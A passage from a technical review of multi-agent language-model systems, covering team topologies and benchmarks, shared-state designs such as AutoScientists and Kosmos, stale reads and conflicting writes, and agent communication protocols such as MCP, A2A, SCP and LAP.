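| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
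| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study company filings while another reads regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their reports. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because they are short sequences in which each action depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up part of a fixed budget, which left less room for reasoning.

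Teams lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all six benchmarks and four topologies. The figures for software repairs and command-line tasks are especially uncertain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The researchers found that teams failed their tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. On average, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time, centralised teams 46.3% and single agents 46.6%.

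Centralised teams may have done better than independent ones because an orchestrator can catch mistakes before combining the results. But the independent teams were unusually weak, because a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Error amplification also had no clear effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between the systems.

The study's most robust finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are a partial exception, since decentralised teams did better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time.

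The researchers combined these patterns into an equation that predicts how well a configuration will perform. On configurations set aside for testing, it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373), though it picks the best topology in 87% of cases. These cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation predicted scores much less accurately on a benchmark that was not used to fit it, so it is a weak guide to laboratory research.

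### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

In June 2025, two AI companies published apparently opposite advice. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, titled a post "Don't Build Multi-Agents", while Anthropic described the advantages of the multi-agent system behind its research product.

Cognition's main objection was that subagents work from too little context. Agentic AI's *Cognition / Devin* summarises one of Cognition's principles as sharing the full record of an agent's work, not just individual messages. A subagent that receives only a short instruction does not know what other agents have already decided. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares this to a game of telephone. In its example, agents copying the video game Flappy Bird might produce a background and a bird that are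 each reasonable alone but do not fit together.

Anthropic recommended teams of agents for tasks with many parallel parts, too much information for one context window, or many complex tools, according to a passage quoted on the community forum of Arize, which makes AI monitoring software. Anthropic's main result, quoted in another post on the forum, was that a team with Claude Opus 4 in charge of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone in an internal research evaluation.

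That comparison did not give the single agent and the team equal budgets. Anthropic reported that single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about fifteen times as many, so a team typically used almost four times as many as a single agent. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributed much of the team's advantage to the extra computing. A team may still be worthwhile when a thorough search is worth more than the tokens it uses.

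The two companies were also discussing different work. Parts of a program have to fit together, while agents searching the literature mostly read and report. In *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, Kellogg (2025) argued that there was no real conflict, because Cognition had itself proposed using a separate model to compress an agent's history, which Kellogg counted as a multi-agent system.

Cognition has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. Ten months after its original post, it announced that Devin now used several agents for a few kinds of work. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), Cognition's new rule allows extra agents to research or review, provided that only one agent writes.

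Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can launch subagents, but delegation remains uncommon. In a study of 7,244 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's similar tool, Codex, agents launched a subagent in only 7.8% of sessions. They usually did so early in a session and did not become more likely to as their context filled up, which suggests that they were not using subagents mainly to relieve long contexts.

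### When splitting the work helps

A team is most justified when the work divides into parts that don't need to share many details, especially when the parts together would overload a single context. Anchan and Sen describe an example from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which models had to work out the results of several investors' transactions from long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0% when it voted among its own answers. A team designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, scored 96.5% and cost 16% more. Systems that designed their own teams gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much.

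Anchan and Sen attribute the experts' success to giving each agent a short, fresh context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the team also had tools that the single model lacked, so splitting the work may not fully explain the improvement. The model must also be able to do each part. With the older GPT-4o, the same design raised the score only from 22.1% to 22.6%.

Splitting a long chain of dependent steps among agents can work if each handoff passes on everything the next agent needs. Meyerson and colleagues used this approach to solve a million-step Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Several agents voted on each move, and the next agents received the exact position of every disk, but few research projects have a state that is so easy to write down.

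Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says communication could also help when agents hold different evidence, use models that make different mistakes, or have a reliable outside check that accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones. The nine studies do not establish how large these benefits are. In a fair comparison, the single agent would have the same outside check.

In the battery study, these conditions favour using several agents to search the sixty papers, since each can read its share without knowing much about the others' work. Planning the test and analysing the data depend much more on earlier details, so one agent with access to the papers and the raw data is the safer choice. If the record grows too long for that agent to use reliably, a new agent should take over and complete several steps before the next handoff. In Anchan and Sen's ledger illustration, a handoff every four or five transactions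 best balances the two taxes.

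## Shared context

Agents can also pass on what they know through shared state, a record kept outside any single agent's context for the whole project. Several agents can read and write it. In the battery study, it could be a table listing each cell's electrolyte batch, test temperature and latest capacity. Shared state differs from other kinds of record mainly in what happens when a fact changes.

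| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | What happens when a fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state | Several agents | Several agents | An agent updates the entry, and later readers see the new value |
| Common transcript | All the agents | All the agents | A new message follows the old one, and both remain |
| Private memory | One agent | The same agent | Other agents see no change |
| Summary | One agent | The next agent | The old value remains until someone writes a new summary |

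To use shared state, an agent has to read part of it into its context. It then works from this copy, which doesn't change when another agent updates the original.

### Blackboard systems

The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s. Its specialist programs communicated only through a shared structure called the blackboard. Each program posted partial results when the blackboard's current contents allowed it to. For example, one could post candidate words for a stretch of sound, and another could join neighbouring words into a likely phrase. A control component chose which program ran next.

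This arrangement suits problems whose steps nobody can plan in advance. In the battery study, an odd capacity reading on the blackboard could prompt the preparation agent to check its log, even though no plan included that step.

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a version with language-model agents. The agents post all their messages to the blackboard, and its contents determine which agents act next, until they reach a consensus. On commonsense, reasoning and mathematics questions, the system had the best average score of those compared and used fewer tokens. These questions are short, so the result is weak evidence about records that grow over months of research.

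### How AutoScientists works

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) applies the idea to computational research. Nine agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, try to improve a program, such as one that predicts whether a drug will block an ion channel in the heart. Three analysts propose experiments, and the other six agents run them. The agents coordinate through five kinds of shared record, without an orchestrator.

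| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Champion | The best program so far, with its settings and instructions for reproducing it |
| Experiment log | Every completed experiment and its effect on the score |
| Forum | Proposals, criticism and announcements of results |
| Team queues | Experiments waiting to run, and which agent has claimed each one |
| Registers of dead ends | Directions that failed, and why |

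A simple program wakes the agents in a fixed rotation. On each turn, an agent reads the shared state, acts, writes its results back and stops. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. An analyst reads the log, looks for settings that nobody has varied, and adds two proposals to its team's queue. It may repeat a registered dead end only if it explains what is different this time.
2. Other agents criticise the proposals on the forum.
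3. An experiment agent claims a proposal, makes the change to a copy of the champion, and trains the new program.
4. The agent compares the new score with the champion's and records the result, including failures.
5. If a team's recent experiments have brought no improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams.

The comparison in step 4 needs care, because training the same program twice gives slightly different scores. The difference comes from the seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. If a lucky score made a worse program the champion, every agent would then build on it, which Gao and colleagues call champion pollution. They estimate the noise, σ, from n pairs of repeated runs:

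σ = √[ Σ (first score − second score)² / 2n ]

A new program that beats the champion by more than 2σ replaces it at once. If it wins by a smaller margin, it has to win again with a second seed.

This check reduces the risk of a false champion but does not remove it. Suppose a change has no real effect, the noise follows a bell curve, and the champion's recorded score equals its true average. The new program beats the champion by more than 2σ about 2% of the time. It wins narrowly about 48% of the time, and half of those wins survive the second seed. The change therefore becomes champion about 26% of the time, compared with 50% without the check. The real rate is probably lower, because a champion's recorded score tends to be lucky and so harder to beat. In one run of 75 experiments, the second seed prevented one promotion.

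### What the shared record contributed

Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a single-agent system using the same model, on 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks. They ranked each result against public human submissions. AutoScientists reached the 74.4th percentile on average and Autoresearch the 66.1st. More than four fifths of the difference came from the nine drug-discovery tasks, and the two systems tied on the six protein tasks.

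Both systems had the same computing time for experiments, but AutoScientists used far more tokens. Its language-model use cost $3,985 in total, compared with $910 for the single agent. A single agent with four times the tokens might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also ran most tasks only once.

Another task was to improve the training of a small language model. AutoScientists took 34 experiments to reach a score that Autoresearch reached after 65, although a longer Autoresearch run eventually matched AutoScientists' final score. The researchers then started both systems from a champion that AutoScientists had found and gave them the same list of dead ends. AutoScientists made seven further improvements in 93 experiments and Autoresearch made none in 100, so a record of past failures was evidently not enough on its own.

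To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them in turn. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

| Task | Complete system | No analysts | No feedback between agents | Fixed teams | No shared state or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-channel blocking (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Cell communication (odds-ratio score) | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
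| Binding to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (error) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

Removing shared state and feedback hurt performance most in the cell-communication task, where the system must identify which signalling molecules act on which types of cell. The benchmark score, an odds ratio rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, fell from 0.924 to 0.435. This means the odds ratio itself fell from about 24 to 1.5, where 1 is no better than chance. But the task had only 81 labelled examples and each version of the system ran once, so luck may explain part of the fall.

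In the heart-channel task, AUROC (the chance that the program ranks a random blocking drug above a random harmless one) fell only from 0.867 to 0.853. The complete system also averaged 0.853 over three runs of this task, so the removal may have had no effect.

The agents in the last column had neither shared state nor feedback. The agents that lacked only feedback still had the champion, the log and the registers of dead ends, so comparing their column with the last one gives a rough idea of what shared state adds. Scores with shared state were much better in cell communication and slightly better in language-model training, but worse in the other two tasks.

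The language-model runs suggest why a shared record can help. Without one, five of the six agents separately discovered the same first improvement. Some later found different improvements, but the agents had no way to combine these in one program.

### Kosmos and its world model

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, data-analysis and literature-search agents carry out up to ten tasks in parallel. Kosmos summarises their results in a shared record, called a structured world model, and queries this record to choose the next tasks. An average run involves about 200 agent sessions, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

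One run used data on the chemistry of cooled mouse brains. An analysis found that the largest changes were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. A literature agent then found that cells save energy in the cold by recycling nucleotides. A later analysis tested whether the cells were making new nucleotides instead, and found little sign of it. The agents could build on each other's findings without reading each other's full transcripts.

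The world model contains summaries, so it can lose details just as a handoff can. Kosmos partly makes up for this with provenance, a record of where each entry came from and how an agent produced it. Every statement in a final report cites either a paper or the code behind it.

Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the cited code or papers, and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those based on literature, and 57.9% (11 of 19) for those that interpreted or combined evidence. The last figure is imprecise because the sample is so small. Kosmos tended to overstate its claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

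Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at the average error rate about five of them would be wrong. Readers can use provenance to find where to check each claim, but not to identify which claims are wrong. It helps least with interpretations, because a conclusion can cite two correct analyses and still not follow from them. The accuracy figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the world model contributed.

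In their review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) call for a record that links each result to the hypothesis that produced it. If agents also recorded their failures, a reader could see how many hypotheses the agents tried before one succeeded.

### Stale reads

A stale read happens when an agent relies on a copy of an entry that has since changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent wrongly says that an order of 60 does not qualify.

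The proposed remedy, Concord, gives each file a version identifier calculated from its contents, so any edit changes the identifier. When a file changes, Concord finds every copy of the old text in the agents' contexts. It corrects the copies directly if the change is small, and otherwise removes them and makes the agents read the file again.

The researchers tested this on 40 questions. They planted a false fact in a file, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the true version. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

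| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received a warning | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord repaired the agent's context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Warnings worked when agents acted on them. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after a warning, and in 6 of the 22 where it did not. Concord also used fewer tokens than any alternative, including doing nothing. But it does not correct summaries or plans that an agent has already based on the old text, and the test version detected only edits made with one tool.

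### Two versions of one dataset

Suppose the battery study has 12 cells with the salt and 12 without. After 500 charging cycles, the cells without salt retain 80% of their capacity on average. Six of the cells with salt retain 88%, but the other six, from contaminated batch 7, retain only 70%. The preparation agent discovers the contamination and saves a new version of the dataset without those six cells. The analysis agent has already read the old version, but an agent checking its analysis reads the new one.

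| | Analysis agent | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | 3f9a | c27e |
| Cells with salt | 12 | 6 |
| Average capacity with salt | 79% | 88% |
| Average capacity without salt | 80% | 80% |
| Conclusion | The salt does not help | The salt helps by 8 points |

If both results are labelled only "battery data", the orchestrator may assume that the agents used different methods. It might then average the two effects and report a gain of 3.5 points, which neither dataset supports. If each result includes its version identifier, a simple program can detect the mismatch before any agent compares the conclusions. The change log then shows that the preparation agent removed six cells because of contamination, and both agents can repeat their work on the same version.

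The identifiers prove that the files differ, but not which one is right. If an agent had removed the six cells only because their results looked bad, the newer file would be the misleading one.

### Conflicting writes

Two agents can also change the same entry at the same time. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested four agents writing to one record, where the latest write replaced the others. In all 20 trials, agents overwrote each other's work without any warning.

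One remedy is a lock, which reserves an entry for one agent and makes the others wait. Another is a version check, which rejects an agent's write if anything the agent read has since changed. AutoScientists uses version checks on its queues so that two agents cannot claim the same experiment. A third remedy is to merge the competing changes.

Agents can conflict even when they write to different entries. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working at the same time. One repaired online services that ran faulty software, and the other made a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the software version before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy ran the faulty software. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have been correct.

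Databases prevent this by guaranteeing serialisability, which means that the outcome is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order. The usual methods use a lot of time and tokens with agents, because agents' tasks take minutes or hours instead of milliseconds. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues chose because the agents' work overlapped, only 13% of uncoordinated trials succeeded. Agents using locks worked only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns, partly because they often ended up waiting for each other indefinitely. Discarding and repeating work after a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

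CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it read has changed. The agent decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps. Compared with taking turns, this was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% on correctness. In a test with a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 5% of trials agents misjudged whether a change mattered. CoAgent also has to be able to undo each write, which is possible for an edited file but not for 500 charging cycles already run on a battery.

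Locks can still be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), locking entries before agents read them eliminated stale reads in every condition tested, while a method based on snapshots left some. But the locking system dropped any operation that encountered a lock, so the team lost that contribution.

Merging, by contrast, can preserve contradictions. Khan had agents write texts together and used a language model to judge them. The model found contradictions in every text when all contributions were kept, and in 85.6% of texts when the latest write replaced the others.

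### False entries that spread

A false entry in shared state can mislead every agent that reads it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams of six agents added claims to a shared memory over six rounds. A separate agent then answered questions using only that memory, so its answers depended on what the teams had added. When the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time with all four models tested, which ranged from small open models to Claude Opus 5.

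Copying makes the problem worse. If the search agent misreads a paper and the experiment agent copies the mistake into its own notes, the writing agent finds two entries that seem to support each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls the end state false consensus, in which acceptance of a false claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

Provenance can expose the copying because both entries lead back to the same paper, so they should count as one piece of evidence. But Li and colleagues found that rules requiring independent sources blocked too many true claims. The rules admitted only 5% to 13% of true claims, compared with 12% to 31% of false ones.

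The most effective rule admitted a claim only if it had new support from a source labelled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. The answering agent then gave false answers 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer most questions. The rule also kept out more than half of the true claims, and it relied on the labels being correct. No practical rule reliably stopped false claims that agents had reworded and labelled authoritative. Having software record which file or paper an agent opened is therefore safer than letting the agent label its own sources.

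### Too much to read

A record of every experiment and discussion soon becomes too long to read in full. AutoScientists therefore shows agents a list of files with their locations, versions, dates and authors, and each agent opens only what it needs. Kosmos queries its world model for a similar reason. Neither study separately measures the benefit of selective reading.

A larger team also writes more for each agent to read. Gao and colleagues tested four team sizes on three tasks, and the largest team, with 14 agents, did not do best on any of them. On one protein task, a team of two scored 0.874 and the team of 14 scored 0.506. The extra reading may be one reason, but larger teams differ in other ways too.

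Selective reading works only if an agent can tell what is relevant from a short description. An analysis agent looking for capacity data might never open a file called "electrolyte preparation log", even though it contains the reason six cells failed. Linking each cell's entry to its batch record would lead the agent to that file.

### Unclear authority

Agents also need to know who may change an entry and whether that entry is a proposal, a finding or a decision. Otherwise, the analysis agent might exclude batch 7 while the preparation agent is still investigating it.

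A simple remedy is to give each entry one owner. Khan's system, S-Bus, is designed for teams in which each agent writes only to its own records but can read shared ones. In a test on planning data systems, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated view of the shared records without S-Bus's version checks, and none of 638 did with them. But preventing outdated reads does not always improve the final work. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, the agents' outputs were coherent whether the shared information was current or outdated.

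Ownership can also be temporary. In AutoScientists, an experiment agent owns a queued experiment from when it claims the experiment until it records the result. After a team discussion, the participating analyst whose name is last alphabetically writes the new list of teams, so that exactly one agent writes it.

In the battery study, the preparation agent could own the batch log and the analysis agent could own the capacity figures. Only the laboratory technician could approve excluding cells. An owner can still be wrong, so other agents need a way to attach an objection to an entry without overwriting it.

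## Communication protocols

When an agent asks for a missing fact or objects to a shared entry, the receiving agent needs to interpret the message correctly. A communication protocol is a set of agreed rules for the form, order and meaning of messages. It can specify up to four things.

| What the protocol fixes | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Does the message reach the right agent, once and in the right order? |
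| Format | Which fields must the message have, and does each hold a number, a text or a list? |
| Meaning | What do the values refer to, in which units, and how certain are they? |
| Obligations | What must the sender or receiver do as a result? |

Suppose the preparation agent in the battery study tells the experiment agent how much salt is in a new batch of electrolyte:

`{"batch": "8", "salt_concentration": 0.5}`

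If the format requires a text and a number, this message is valid, but it can still mislead the experiment agent in three ways.

- **Unit.** The preparation agent means 0.5% by mass, and the experiment agent assumes 0.5 moles per litre. If a mole of the salt weighs 160 grams and a litre of electrolyte weighs 1,200 grams, the true amount is 6 grams per litre and the assumed amount is 80, about 13 times as much.
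- **Sample.** The figure belongs to batch 7, and the preparation agent typed the wrong number.
- **Certainty.** The figure is the amount the preparation agent planned to add, but the experiment agent takes it for a measurement.

A stricter format could require a unit, a sample identifier, a margin of error and a label showing whether the value is planned or measured. A program could then reject any message without a unit, but it could detect a wrong unit only by comparing it with other information, such as the weight of salt in the preparation log. The extra fields also wouldn't define the agents' obligations, such as whether the experiment agent may start work or whether the preparation agent must send a correction if the figure changes.

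Current protocols are strongest at delivering messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compares 18 of them on communication, syntax and semantics, which roughly correspond to delivery, format and meaning. It finds most of them comparatively mature in communication. For example, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) meets all three communication criteria but only partly meets one of the three semantic criteria.

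### Requests, claims and promises

Earlier researchers put more effort into defining what messages mean. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) dates from the early 1990s, and a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents developed FIPA-ACL later that decade. Both languages label each message with the kind of act the sender is performing. In FIPA-ACL, an agent uses "request" to ask the receiver to do something, "inform" to make a claim, and "agree" to promise to do what another agent requested. Without such a label, "0.5% salt in batch 8" could be a measurement, an order or a promise.

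FIPA-ACL defines these labels by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the claim and does not believe that the receiver already knows whether the claim is true. The main objection is that the receiver cannot inspect the sender's beliefs, so it cannot tell whether the sender followed the rule. Asking a language model what it believes does not help much, because the answer is another message that the receiver cannot check against the model's beliefs. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LAP* that this part of FIPA-ACL proved impractical to implement and verify in working systems.

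From the late 1990s, Munindar Singh and other computer scientists proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. A commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

In a commitment, the debtor owes the creditor a result once a condition holds. For example, the preparation agent (debtor) may promise the analysis agent (creditor) a measured concentration within a day if the analysis agent requests one. Anyone with the message log can check whether the request arrived and whether the reply came in time. Making a claim can also create a commitment, such as a duty to produce the supporting measurement if another agent challenges the claim.

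Readers cannot tell from the log whether the measurement is correct. Breaking a promise also has no consequences for a language model, so commitments are most useful when software enforces them, for example by withholding batch 8 until the measurement arrives. A blocker similarly forbids an action until someone meets a stated condition.

The newest protocols mostly rely on the language model to interpret messages. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which designers accepted less formally defined meanings in return for ordinary web technology and simpler ways for agents to find each other. ACP kept some of the older approach and, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), labels messages as proposals, acceptances, rejections or counter-offers.

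### One task through two protocols

Two protocols now dominate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, that IBM merged ACP into A2A in August 2025, and that one foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP.

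Suppose the battery team wants an outside laboratory to measure the salt in batch 8. The team's orchestrator uses A2A to delegate the task to the laboratory's agent, which uses MCP to run its analysis software. The table shows how the task moves through both protocols, based on Ghumare's guide and the Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026).

| Step | A2A: orchestrator to laboratory agent | MCP: laboratory agent to analysis software |
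|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The orchestrator downloads an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists the laboratory agent's skills and how to reach it | The laboratory agent requests a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts |
| Request | The orchestrator sends text, files or structured data, and receives a task with its own identifier | The laboratory agent names a tool and supplies the inputs |
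| Status | The task's state is submitted, working, input required or authorisation required, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | Quick calls return a result directly; for long jobs, the software can return an identifier for checking progress |
| Artifact | The laboratory agent returns a product such as a report or data file | The software returns text, images or structured data |
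| Error | Named errors cover illegal steps, such as cancelling a finished task | One kind of error covers faulty requests, and another covers problems the agent may be able to fix, such as a value out of range |

Both protocols rely on schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the fields a message must contain and the type of each value. If an MCP tool has a schema for its output, the server running the tool must return data that fits it. The receiving software should check the data, but MCP doesn't require this.

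Long jobs have been a weak point for communication protocols. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that a simple request and response suits scientific work poorly, because experiments run for a long time and their state keeps changing. MCP's latest version, from July 2026, partly addresses this with an optional extension that lets an agent check, update or cancel a long job (Model Context Protocol, *2026 07 28 release candidate*, 2026).

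A2A's "input required" state is useful when a request is ambiguous. If the orchestrator asked for "the salt concentration" without naming a batch, the laboratory agent could pause and ask which batch. But the agent has to notice the ambiguity itself, and the failed runs in the benchmark by Wan and colleagues suggest that agents rarely ask even when they can.

Agents can also follow conflicting protocol rules. Ghumare writes that an agent that sends an A2A message normally waits until the task ends or needs input, but a copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an immediate reply. An orchestrator designed to wait could mistake that reply for the end of the task. Each request should therefore state its A2A version, and an agent that receives no version number defaults to the old version 0.3.

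### What MCP and A2A leave undefined

MCP does not require tools to state the units of the numbers they return. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool's schema requires the temperature to be a number but mentions Celsius only in a free-text description. A server that returned 72, meaning degrees Fahrenheit, would pass the check. A tool's developer can prevent some of these mistakes by adding a required unit field with a short list of allowed values. The July 2026 version of the specification also supports conditional rules, so a schema could set one upper limit for percentages and another for moles per litre.

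MCP no longer keeps track of a session between an agent and a server. If a tool creates something that later calls will use, such as a sample record, it returns an identifier that the model has to supply in those calls. The release notes present this as an advantage because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools, but the model can also pass the wrong one. If the laboratory agent sends the identifier for batch 7 instead of batch 8, and has permission to use both, the call succeeds and returns a correct measurement of batch 7.

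A2A treats each agent as a closed box. The orchestrator can see the laboratory agent's card, messages, task state and artifacts, but not its tools, memory or plan. This lets organisations work together without exposing their internal systems, but makes errors harder to find. The status "completed" means only that the laboratory agent has finished, not that its result is right or that the orchestrator has accepted it. A completed task also cannot receive more messages, so if the analysis agent later finds a mistake, the orchestrator has to open a new task.

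Permissions are another gap. An A2A agent can pause and request authorisation, and the request can pass from agent to agent until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A deliberately does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If a technician approves "the test on batch 8", the protocol does not specify whether a second test at a higher temperature needs new approval. Developers can add such rules through extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* finds that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance.

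### Protocols designed for science

The Science Context Protocol (SCP) extends MCP from single tool calls to whole experiments. In *SCP*, Jiang, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe a central Hub connected to servers in laboratories and data centres. Each server registers its instruments, software and datasets with the Hub, listing what each one can do and what inputs it needs.

Every experiment has a permanent identifier and a record of its goals, settings and data locations. When a researcher or an agent states a goal, the Hub proposes and ranks several plans, with estimates of cost and risk. It turns the chosen plan into a list of operations, each with its tool, inputs, expected outputs and the earlier steps it depends on. The Hub sends out the operations in order and checks the results. For a physical operation, it reads the instrument's sensors to confirm that it took place. If a check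 fails, the Hub can pause the later steps.

Each request also carries the experiment's identifier and the user's credentials, so the Hub can enforce each experiment's permissions and record who did what. In the battery study, the identifier would link the concentration of batch 8 to the cells that contain it. The Hub stores each version of the plan, so a researcher could later compare the planned temperature with the one the rig used.

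SCP runs on a discovery platform called Intern-Discovery, where agents can use it to reach more than 1,600 tools. That number doesn't measure how many experiments the agents have completed or how many errors the protocol has prevented.

Zhu and colleagues designed the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), an alternative to SCP, for communication between agents and instruments. It gives each instrument its own agent and a signed card that lists the instrument's abilities, physical limits and calibration. They argue that SCP lacks four features that LAP provides.

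| LAP feature | How it would work in the battery study |
|---|---|
| Physical units | Every input and result must have a unit, and software rejects a temperature beyond the rig's limits |
| Reservations | An agent books the charging rig for a fixed time, and no other agent can control it until the booking ends |
| Operator approval | A technician approves a hazardous test with particular settings, and the approval is void if any setting changes |
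| Measurement records | Every result must have a margin of error, a calibration reference and details of the conditions |

The approval rule would close the gap in A2A, because a second test at a higher temperature would need a new approval. LAP differs less from SCP on reservations, since SCP's Hub already warns when plans compete for an instrument. LAP goes further by locking the instrument.

Nobody has yet tested LAP at scale, and Zhu and colleagues argue for its benefits without experiments. Its measurement record would have solved much of the concentration problem, because the preparation agent could not have left out the unit. But an agent can still fill in a required field incorrectly, and a correctly formatted result can cite Tuesday's faulty calibration.

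### Comparing protocols on the same task

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared A2A, ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora on several kinds of work, keeping each team's model, prompts, tools and topology the same. In one test, agents answered questions about documents. In another, a coordinator divided 1,000 requests among four workers. In a third, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and later let them rejoin.

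| Measure | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tasks with a valid, complete answer (average number) | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Time to finish 1,000 requests (minutes) | 40.5 | 40.3 | 47.4 | 55.0 |
| Time to recover from a shutdown (seconds) | 8.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Share of the earlier answer rate kept after a shutdown | 99% | 92% | 87% | 81% |

The protocols clearly differed in speed on the queue of requests, though A2A and ACP were too close to tell apart. Differences in how each protocol opens connections and handles waiting requests are a more likely cause than message format, which adds too little time to explain the gap. Even with 32 agents, the slowest protocol took only 34 milliseconds to encode and decode a message, while average responses took 9 to 13 seconds.

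The success figures are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues suggest that A2A's lightweight messages suit teams led by a planner. That might explain faster answers, but it's less clear why the same agents, with the same prompts, would complete more tasks. The main results also include no margins of error for the document tasks.

Another result suggests caution in attributing differences in recovery time to the protocols. The researchers built a program that picks a protocol for each job. It picked A2A for the shutdown test, and the agents recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds for A2A without the program. Since both used A2A, the 1.45-second difference must come from the surrounding software or from chance, and it is far larger than the differences between protocols.

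In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) compared A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which is built around free text but can also carry structured data. Their agents took a transcribed spoken question, found relevant Reddit communities and searched them. The table shows average times on one of their three machines, including times for two software packages that implement A2A.

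| Part of the work | NLIP | A2A, official package | A2A, second package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the communities to the search agent | 8 ms | 66 ms | 32 ms |
| Whole task | 778 ms | 859 ms | 781 ms |

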